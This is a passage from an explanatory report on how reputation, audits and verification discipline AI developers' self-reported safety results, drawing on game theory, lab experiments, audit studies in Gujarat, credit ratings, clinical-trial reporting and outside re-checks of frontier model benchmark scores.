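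The yes-or-no auditor of the running example creates no such temptation. Under the developer's favourite rule, a model that passes is 50% likely to be safe and the auditor clears it. The developer already has the most it can get, so it gains nothing by proving the model safe. Dai and colleagues show that an equilibrium with the full commitment payoff then exists, whatever auditors believe about extra tests. Other equilibria may be worse for the developer. If auditors think any number of extra tests is possible, there is also an equilibrium that they would prefer, in which the public test reveals the truth and the developer earns 0.25.

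Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion with even less commitment. Their model has no public test, and the developer runs all its tests in private. They show that the developer can still earn its commitment payoff if it can always run at least one test and the auditor has a suitable way to punish unexpected disclosures.

In the running example, suppose the developer can run a test either once or twice, with equal probability. It uses a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes 24% of the time on each run. It runs the test as often as it can and publishes a pass if it gets one. One unsafe model in three then produces a pass to publish, and the developer earns 0.50, the same as if it had committed.

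Taken at face value, one pass on this test means the model is 58% likely to be safe. The auditor puts the probability at only 50% because it allows for failed attempts it hasn't seen. So an auditor may need to discount a result even after verifying it completely.

The equilibrium is fragile if some developers can't test at all. They have nothing to publish, and the auditor has to refuse any developer that publishes nothing, or others would hide their failures by staying silent. Some safe models then aren't cleared, which never happens under the developer's favourite rule. Arieli and Stewart's general condition implies that any chance of having no test makes the full 0.50 unattainable here. The loss can be small, though. If one developer in ten can't test, the same strategy earns 0.45.

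The two papers disagree about graded decisions because they differ on what an auditor may believe after a surprising result. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, an auditor that unexpectedly sees proof that a model is safe may still conclude that it is unsafe. This response stops the developer from running the conclusive test. Dai and colleagues require auditors to accept proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition becomes equivalent to that of Dai and colleagues for a developer that wants clearance whether or not its model is safe. Requiring auditors to accept proof seems right for AI audits, since an evaluator with conclusive evidence of safety is unlikely to treat it as evidence of danger.

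Both models have a single round, so neither includes reputation. They still matter for reputation because a record of accurate published results shows only that the developer doesn't forge what it publishes. A developer can earn a reputation for publishing everything only if auditors can detect missing results.

### One auditor that keeps coming back

Fudenberg and Levine's bound also depends on auditors being short-lived. An institution that expects to review the developer's next ten models may avoid relying on a report for fear that the developer will later punish it for doing so.

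Mailath and Samuelson give an example based on work by Klaus Schmidt. Two partners can each earn 10 per round by cooperating fully. Instead, in every second round, the junior partner takes an action that earns it 9 and costs the senior partner almost 8. The junior partner would earn more by always cooperating, but it fears that the senior partner might be a type that tolerates only this alternating pattern. That type would punish any break in the pattern forever, leaving the junior partner with at most 1 per round.

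If the junior partner gives this type a probability of 10%, it earns at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 on average by breaking the pattern and about 9.5 by keeping to it. So the junior partner keeps to the pattern, and the senior partner earns little more than 1 per round, no matter how patient it is. The senior partner's good record doesn't help, because the punishing type would have the same record.

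This fear would do less damage in the running example, because the auditor risks little by trusting the developer. It can always go back to refusing every model, which makes it right 75% of the time. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is a type that starts calling every model safe if the auditor relies on its reports too often. A patient auditor that took the risk would be right about 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 75% = 97.5% of the time. To do as well without taking that risk, it would have to rely on at least 90% of "safe" reports. The fear could therefore reduce the developer's payoff from honesty by about a tenth.

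General guarantees must hold even under much worse suspicions. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, identifies a class of games in which the long-lived player still gets at least its commitment payoff if it is patient enough. In these games, the commitment that player would most like to make holds the opponent to the lowest payoff anyone could force on it, so the opponent has no worse punishment to fear. The chain store game is one example, because the prospect of a price war makes a rival prefer to stay out, and the chain can do nothing to make staying out worse.

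Honest reporting doesn't qualify because it makes the auditor right 100% of the time, which leaves it with a lot to lose. The one-in-three rule keeps the auditor's accuracy to 75%, but the auditor then does just as well by refusing every model. The guarantee must allow for that, so it is 0.

*Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, by Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, gives a weaker bound that covers other games. The bound is the long-lived player's lowest payoff across all responses that give its opponent at least the minimum the opponent can guarantee itself. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the bound is 2.25, while the commitment payoff is 3. In the AI example, the auditor always gets its minimum of 75% by refusing everything, so the bound is 0 for every reporting rule.

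A long-lived auditor may not always give its best response, even if it doesn't suspect that the developer is a strange punishing type. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the only possible types are strategic and committed. The long-lived player always does what the committed type would do, and its opponent expects this. Yet the opponent gives its best response only half the time, as decided by a public coin toss, so the long-lived player earns 1 instead of 2. The opponent keeps to this arrangement because of how the strategic type would react to any departure from it. An auditor in a similar equilibrium would rely on only some of the reports that it fully believed. In the model of Mathevet and colleagues, this almost never happens when the developer is patient.

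Noise made reputations slower to build and impossible to keep, but it can help here. Celentani and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the long-lived player sees only an imperfect signal of what its opponent did. The player will then sometimes react to things the opponent didn't do, so the opponent gradually learns how it responds to everything and stops fearing hidden punishments. If the player is much more patient than its opponent, it can then earn as much as if it had committed to a complete plan of rewards and punishments, which may exceed the ordinary commitment payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, this payoff is almost 1.5 per round when there is little noise, while the bounds of Schmidt and of Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas guarantee only the 0 that the player could secure anyway.

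The result requires the opponent to give some probability to a very wide range of types, and the player must be more patient when there is less noise. It also may not fit a regulator, whose decision to clear a model is usually public. It fits customers better, because a developer can see its sales but not how much each customer relies on its reports.

Celentani and colleagues suggest thinking of the less patient opponent as a group of identical players who take turns and watch each other's rounds. If five evaluators took turns reviewing a developer, and they and the developer all had δ = 0.98, each evaluator would give its own next review about 90% of the weight of its current one. With fifty evaluators, the figure would be 36%. As more evaluators share the work, each has less to fear from the developer's later behaviour, and the situation gets closer to that of the short-lived auditors in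 the original theorems.

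## Laboratory experiments and simulations

In a laboratory, experimenters can have people play the games that these models describe. Because they control the share of honest types and know whether each report was true, they can measure how often people lie and how much others discount what they hear. But AI developers are organisations with far more at stake than students playing for small sums, and the truth about their AI systems may take years to emerge. Experiments are therefore better evidence about how reputations work than about how often developers mislead auditors.

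### Reputations for repaying and for fighting

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan decides whether to repay it. Borrowers usually earn more by keeping the money, but each has a small chance of being assigned payoffs that make repaying the better choice. In equilibrium, even borrowers who would rather keep the money repay in early rounds, so that lenders will think they might prefer to repay. These borrowers default more often as the end approaches.

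After playing the game many times, people behaved roughly as predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders held a "homemade" belief that there was a 17% chance, on top of the chance set by the experimenters, that a borrower would prefer to repay.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound depends on this kind of starting belief. If auditors in the running example started at 17% instead of 5%, the developer could make at most 4 admissions under distrust, rather than 7.

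However, the 17% doesn't seem to be a stable feature of how people think. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs couldn't explain why. Their data also implied a level of homemade belief other than 17%. If the figure doesn't carry over from one lending experiment to another, we can't use it to estimate how much faith a regulator has in an AI company.

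Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain store game with one monopolist facing a series of eight possible rivals. Monopolists who would earn more in the current round by sharing the market often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no monopolists who preferred to fight. Selten's backward reasoning predicts no fighting when rivals are sure that the monopolist prefers to share. Rivals may have suspected that some monopolists preferred to fight, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues also rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model, which relies on that suspicion.

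### Building credibility before a big lie

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tested whether people save a lie for the round that matters most. Their 417 participants in Paris, mostly undergraduates, earned about €15 on average.

In each of 20 rounds, a sender learns whether a number is 0 or 1 and reports it to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks any value between 0 and 1 and earns more the closer it is to the number, while human senders earn more the further away it is. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth. Receivers find out after each round whether the message was true, and the fifth round counts five times as much as any other.

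The obvious way to deceive is to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. In equilibrium, only 14% of human senders should do this, because if more did, receivers would distrust the fifth message and the strategy would stop working. In the experiment, 28% did. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

| Version of the game | Predicted use of the trick | Observed use |
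|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what senders want | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 14% | 5% |

In theory, the trick should become less common when there are fewer honest computers and more common when the stakes are higher. But halving the number of computers hardly changed how often the trick was used, and doubling the stakes made it less common.

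The receivers' choices also show how much they discounted each message. A receiver who thinks a message has a 30% chance of being false does best by choosing a value 0.3 away from it. After four true messages, the fifth was false about half the time, but receivers chose values only about 0.29 away from it on average. They therefore trusted the message too much in the round that mattered most. In the other rounds, when little was at stake, receivers who hadn't yet seen a lie tended to discount messages too much.

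Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that most receivers expect human senders to lie half the time in every round, whatever has happened so far. After four true messages, such a receiver puts the probability of facing a computer at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16), or 80%, and so sees only a 10% chance that the fifth is false. The results roughly fit a population in which three-quarters of players reason in this simplified way. An auditor would make the same mistake if it judged a developer's most valuable release by the developer's average record on ordinary ones.

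People played the whole game several times with different partners, and receivers learned from being fooled. By the last two games, 30% of receivers who had already encountered the trick became more cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers also knew what senders wanted, 60% of those who had encountered the trick became more cautious, and it no longer benefited senders from the third game onwards. AI auditors know that developers want clearance, but they may see too few releases that matter this much to have much chance to learn from being fooled.

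The 28% isn't a forecast for developers because, unlike them, senders in this game always want the receiver to be wrong.

### Lies that a check can't expose

Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers always learned whether they had heard a lie. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) studied what happens when some lies cannot be proven. Its main experiment had 162 participants in Lyon, mainly students, who earned about €18 on average.

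A project manager sees three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The investor then decides whether to invest, and the manager earns more if they do. Afterward, both see one card drawn at random, and a star means the investment succeeds. A blank card proves that a claim of three stars was a lie. If the manager claimed two stars, a single draw can't expose a lie, because both a star and a blank are consistent with the claim.

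Some pairs stayed together for all 27 rounds, so managers could build a reputation with their investor. Other players changed partners every round. The table covers managers who lied at least once and shows how often they told each lie when they had the chance.

| Type of lie | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 28% | 1% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 31% | 3% |
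| Claims three stars, has two | 42% | 17% |
| Lie that one draw can't expose | 52% | 47% |

Reputation nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be exposed but had no clear effect on lies that a single draw couldn't expose. Investors earned almost the same with a fixed partner (154.5 tokens a round) as without one (152.3). They would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth.

Investors punished lies they could prove. In fixed pairs, they invested 16% of the time in the round after an exposed lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that didn't expose one. They also relied less on claims that were harder to check. With a fixed partner, they backed 73% of two-star claims, which one draw couldn't disprove, and 92% of three-star claims, which one draw could disprove. When a computer guaranteed that the claims were true, they backed 97% of both.

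An investor with a fixed partner could have caught more lies by counting how often the card was blank after a two-star claim. If a manager's two-star claims are honest, the card is blank one time in three, so a much higher rate suggests lying. But investors who had seen more blanks after two-star claims weren't significantly less likely to back the next one, although they became less willing to do so over time. This is a problem for any reputation that allows occasional lies, since auditors have to keep this kind of count. The investors had 27 rounds to count, which would be nine years of AI releases at three a year.

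Many of a developer's claims resemble the two-star announcement. For example, a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a low risk of one and a fairly high risk. Tergiman and Villeval's results suggest that reputation would do more to keep a developer honest about benchmark scores that outsiders can reproduce than about its overall judgement of risk.

Auditors may also be limited to checking part of a report. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), a sender is given two numbers from 1 to 9 and makes a claim about both to a receiver, who sees only one of them before deciding whether to accept. The sender always wants the receiver to accept, but the receiver wants to accept only if the numbers add up to at least 11. In one version the receiver chooses which number to see, and in the other the sender chooses.

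In theory, the receiver can do equally well in both versions by accepting every sender with a 7 or higher and rejecting the rest. This makes it right about 81% of the time, compared with 56% if it rejected everyone. Receivers in the experiment did worse, but they earned about the same in both versions. When senders chose which number to reveal, they usually revealed the higher one and exaggerated the lower one. When receivers chose, they were less likely to see the higher number. Letting a developer choose which result to prove may therefore make an auditor's decisions only slightly worse, as long as the auditor assumes it is seeing the best one. The game had a single round, so a developer that built up a record over many partial checks might behave differently.

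### What binding adds

The experiment closest to this report's main question, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), directly varied the strength of the sender's commitment. The figures here come from the 2019 working paper, in which 384 New York University undergraduates earned an average of about $37.

The game is nearly the same as the running example. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. The sender first announces a reporting rule, then sees the ball and may secretly change the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and otherwise from the secret revision. With full commitment (100%), the sender's best rule is to call every red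 ball and half the blue ones red.

Some senders could say anything, while others could stay silent but not name the wrong colour. To measure how much information senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the true colour and the guess that a receiver who used Bayes' rule perfectly would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything.

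| Chance that the announced rule binds | False messages allowed: predicted | Observed | Only silence allowed: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, a commitment that held 80% of the time produced about as much information as a perfect one, while a commitment that held 20% of the time produced none. This fits the earlier example of managers overriding a safety team, where commitment was worthless if it held less than two-thirds of the time. The theoretical cutoff for this urn is 50%.

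When the rule bound senders 80% of the time, the rules they announced had an average score of 0.43, but the secret revisions they made when they could scored 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this. When the rule always bound, they were 40 percentage points more likely to act on a "red" message if the announced rule made it convincing than if it didn't. When the rule bound only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points. An announced reporting policy had little effect in this game unless something enforced it.

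Under commitment, senders conveyed less information than predicted when they could lie, and more than predicted when they could withhold the truth but not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to senders who behave as if they had no power to commit. These senders call every ball red if they can lie, so the receiver learns nothing. When lying is impossible, they report every red ball, and the receiver can always work out the color.

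Preventing false statements helped receivers more than binding senders to rules of their own choice. With full commitment, the theory predicts the same amount of information whether or not senders can lie, but the observed scores were 0.77 when senders couldn't lie and 0.34 when they could. A regulator might therefore learn more by making false reports difficult than by holding developers to their own reporting policies. However, the experiment's software blocked false statements automatically, while a regulator would have to find out which statements were false.

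Most receivers behaved like the customers with different cutoffs described earlier, so the share who acted on a message rose gradually with the strength of the evidence.

Fréchette and colleagues point out that, in a single round, an 80% commitment resembles a reputation of 80%. But players in their experiment changed partners every round, so no sender had a record to protect. Ettinger and Jehiel, and Tergiman and Villeval, let senders build a record but gave them no way to bind themselves. These experiments tested reputation and commitment in different games, so none of the results shows how close reputation comes to commitment.

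### Simulated auditors and developers

Simulations can include more participants and longer audit schedules than a laboratory game. But a programmer's rules or a language model's answers determine what the simulated companies do, so the results show what those assumptions imply and aren't evidence of how real companies behave.

Two recent simulations of AI governance have little to do with repeated checks of self-reports. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play developers, regulators, users and media commentators. Each game lasted one round, so no player could build a reputation. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market over 40 rounds, but an independent evaluator, not the developers, published the scores. Keeping test questions secret brought scores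 closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks and further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) comes closer. It simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, while an auditor checks some of them. The results illustrate the earlier point that checks have to be unpredictable. A company that knows which rounds will be checked passes every audit, but it no longer does when the auditor picks rounds at random and keeps the choice secret. Checking more often after finding a discrepancy doesn't help when the company knows the schedule, because the scheduled checks never find one.

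The company can also hide an exaggeration by reporting on fewer cases, since the auditor has to allow for chance. Under the simulation's basic rule, the margin of error for a reported rate of 35% is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9 with 100. An exaggeration of 5 points would therefore exceed the margin with 1,000 cases but not with 100. Burnat and Davidson also test an auditor that guards against this by flagging any report based on too few cases. Their simulated company has no payoffs, so the results show which tricks would work against each kind of auditor, but not whether a company that cared about its reputation would use them.

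## Repeatedly checked self-reports in other industries

Firms in other industries have reported to regulators and investors for decades, with much more at stake than the students in these experiments. In a few cases, researchers have measured how often the reports were true. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the auditing rules for a randomly chosen group.

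### Auditors that the factory hires

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. In the model's terms, the audit firm makes the report, and the regulator is the auditor who decides whether to rely on it.

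Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). To check the reports' accuracy, they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the audit firms' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

Under the existing rules, audit firms reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the audit firms' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit lets a factory pass without drawing attention.

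The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. This is close to the equilibrium in which the auditor ignores every report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some audit firms were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

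The rules did include safeguards. The regulator could ban an audit firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could shop around, so an audit firm had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Fudenberg and Levine's long-lived player has a reputation with the people who decide whether to rely on it. The audit firm also had a reputation with its customers, who wanted the opposite of what the regulator wanted. Caring about future business could therefore make its reports worse. (Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence, in a separate paper, that firms known for accuracy could charge more even in this market.)

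### Changing who pays and checking the results

About half of the factories, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each one an audit firm and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

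The table covers all pollutants near the end of the second year. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that audit firms never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, their reports were less accurate than shown.

| | Factory hires and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings the audit firm reported as compliant | 85% | 67% |
| Readings the engineers found compliant | 56% | 62% |
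| Violations reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Reports of compliance that were true | 66% | 92% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory on the new system than at one on the old. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining. The difference is also hard to reconcile with each firm having a fixed reporting rule, since the same firm reported differently under different incentives.

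About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at factories on the new system than at those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

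### How much of the improvement came from checking

The experiment can't separate the effect of checking from that of random assignment or central payment, because the researchers introduced all three together. Duflo and colleagues expect that checks alone would have given auditors weak incentives, since auditors known for leniency would still have won business. They also doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, because audit firms could have kept the extra money without doing more work.

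Some evidence suggests that the checks mattered, although it doesn't come from random variation. When pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution at factories on the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Pay could depend on accuracy only because engineers were checking the readings.

The other evidence comes from surprise checks that the researchers made late in the experiment at factories under the old rules. Audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at such factories, even though the factories still paid them. This evidence, which Duflo and colleagues consider tentative, suggests that the possibility of a check can improve reports without a change in who pays the auditor, but the experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last.

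### Credit ratings and the value of other business

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused the agencies of deliberately giving lax ratings to complex products built from home loans. The agencies replied that doing so would have put their reputations at too much risk.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a repeated game to examine the defence that reputation disciplines credit rating agencies. They found that it does so only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from business other than rating complex products.

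In the running example, income from other business can help keep the developer honest. Under ordinary repetition, the developer stayed honest only if its patience was at least 0.8. If its reputation also brought in 0.25 per round from other business, which it would lose if auditors caught it lying, patience of about 0.67 would be enough. Without that income, a boom that made lying today worth 3 would raise the required patience to 0.92.

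Other income helps keep a rating agency honest only if customers would take that business away after a scandal. Investors might still trust an agency's ratings of ordinary company bonds after it misjudged a complex product. An agency also has no record to protect when it first rates a new kind of product. AI developers may likewise have no record to protect when a new model needs a new kind of safety evaluation.

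A 2011 study by the economists John Griffin and Dragon Tang, summarised by Duflo and colleagues, provides direct evidence that some ratings before the crisis were too favourable. It compared two teams at an agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are investments backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored these products made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team therefore understood the risk better than the agency's ratings reflected.

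In a study from the same year, Günter Strobl and Han Xia looked more directly at whether it matters who pays. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but the findings are consistent with the results from Gujarat.

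Investors can also take years to discover that ratings are inaccurate. Suppose an agency says that each of 100 bonds has a 1% chance of default, when the true chance is 3%. If the defaults are independent, there is a 19% chance that at most one bond will default and the agency will look accurate. If the true chance were 1%, there would be an 8% chance that three or more bonds would default and the agency would look careless. But defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so several good years provide even less evidence that the ratings are accurate.

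Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which borrowers would no longer pay the agency directly. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat. But removing the conflict of interest might not be enough. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that an agency can care about its reputation without caring whether its ratings are reliable. Similarly, the doctor in Ely and Välimäki's model gives bad advice to look good.

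### Clinical trials with missing results

In the United States, a 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors include drug companies, universities and government bodies. Anyone can look up whether a registered trial's results are overdue, so a missed deadline is easy to see, though the trial's findings may stay hidden.

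*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and late for another 964. They had not submitted any for the remaining 1,523. The share submitted on time had not improved since July 2018.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine.

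They also set up a public website that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. The list was still being updated in November 2026 (Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*), so sponsors have faced public exposure for years. Many still don't report. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered by the law. The share in the 2019 count was 36%, but the two counts used different criteria, so they don't establish how much reporting has improved. In Europe, fewer than half of the trials legally required to post results fully complied on time (Citeline, *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

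In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. By July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed only eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more letters sent in October. A sponsor that ignores the deadline for submitting trial data is therefore very unlikely to face a penalty.

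Pressure from outsiders seems to have achieved little by itself. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) wrote to sponsors with poor compliance records. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (UAEM, 2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and fell at some. By contrast, UAEM describes the FDA's few formal notices as highly successful. Neither effort had a control group, and the FDA chose which sponsors to pursue, so this is only weak evidence that the threat of a fine explains the difference.

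After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and government. The odds for the most experienced sponsors were about 12 times those for the least experienced. Large companies may have more reputation to protect, but they may also have more staff to handle the paperwork. Lawyers quoted by Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, suggest that some sponsors don't know about the duty to report or forget the deadline, so a missing result doesn't prove that the sponsor is hiding bad news.

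Reporting was much more complete when a trial supported an approved drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered and for 10 of the 101 that it didn't. Results for 32 of the 41 were posted within 30 days of the drug's approval.

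This was a before-and-after comparison of a small group of successful drugs, so other changes may have contributed. It also provides little evidence about drugs that failed. Still, it suggests that sponsors can report completely when a trial matters to a regulator's decision. An auditor of AI models could try refusing to consider a model until the developer had reported every evaluation on an agreed list.

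### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In return, the agency gets information it might not have found itself. If disclosure is a reliable sign of a well-run company, the agency can also focus its inspections on other companies.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that after facilities disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves, they had on average fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. The evidence for these changes was strong at facilities with clean past records, but not at those with more troubled histories.

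In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified. Because companies chose whether to disclose, the results don't establish that disclosure caused the improvement. Managers who had already decided to improve might have been more willing to disclose violations.

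The 2008 result suggests that regulators should read a disclosure together with the company's record. In the earlier example from Mathevet and colleagues' model, an admission would raise a reputation from 5% to only about 6%. An AI developer that reports one embarrassing result gives some evidence of honesty, but not enough to outweigh a poor record.

However, a regulator that trusts a company inspects it less and so learns less about whether it still deserves that trust, as in the earlier model of costly checks.

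### How well these cases compare with AI

The industries differ in how often anyone checks, how easily the truth comes out and who controls the checker:

| Case | Frequency of checks | How outsiders learn the truth | Independence of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Three audit visits a year, with little checking of the audits | Someone has to repeat the measurements | Factory chooses and pays the audit firm |
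| Gujarat, new system | Engineers repeat 20% of measurements | Usually within weeks of the audit | Random assignment and central payment |
| Credit ratings | Agencies can revise ratings, and investors can watch for defaults | Often after years | Borrower usually pays the agency |
| Clinical trials | Anyone can check for overdue results | Missing results may never appear | Public regulator, but very few penalties |
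| Self-disclosed violations | Less scrutiny for companies with clean records that disclose | Through disclosures and inspections | Public regulator |

The FDA doesn't depend on clinical trial sponsors for business, and anyone can see which results are late. That wasn't enough to get sponsors to report on time, because they rarely lose anything by missing the deadline. In Gujarat, accurate reports could lead to severe penalties for the dirtiest factories, and those were the ones that cleaned up. Reputation can discipline a developer only if auditors, customers or regulators treat the developer differently after a bad report.

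Like the auditors in Gujarat, an evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the developer can choose it or decide how much access it gets. The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so the researchers could assign firms at random each year. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need this kind of preparation. Engineers could also repeat a pollution reading with the same standard method, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe.

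Credit ratings illustrate the risks of slow evidence and booming new products, but a rating agency judges other companies' products. An AI developer reporting on its own model has a more direct interest in the result. The agencies also rated thousands of products, which gave researchers enough defaults and downgrades to study. A developer that releases three models a year will produce a much shorter record.

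Clinical trials are the closest match for the problem of unpublished results, although many sponsors are universities with little commercial interest in the outcome. Sponsors have to register covered trials, so outsiders can count the ones with missing results. AI auditors may have no comparable list to reveal an evaluation that a developer ran without telling anyone.

The evidence on self-disclosure is the hardest to apply to AI developers. Toffel and Short could compare many facilities with long histories of inspections, and pollution regulators have legal standards that define a violation. A frontier developer has a short record and wrote many of its safety commitments itself. An auditor therefore has less basis to judge which developers have the kind of clean record that made facilities' self-policing believable.

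## Frontier developers' reported results against independent checks

Nobody has repeated a random sample of AI developers' measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But outsiders have re-run some of the developers' published test scores and reviewed some of their risk reports. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can re-run a benchmark, while a reviewer of a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" can do little more than examine the argument for it.

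### A score for a model that wasn't yet on sale

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. The problems also differed, as OpenAI used a set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two scores, because with that many problems, chance would typically shift the difference by about 4 percentage points.

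The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, measured 76% for the December version of o3 on its first set of puzzles and 53% for the released version at a medium setting. Because ARC Prize ran both tests itself, the drop can't come from OpenAI grading its own work. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower FrontierMath figure, close to what Epoch later found. The 25% was therefore probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but a poor guide to the product customers got four months later.

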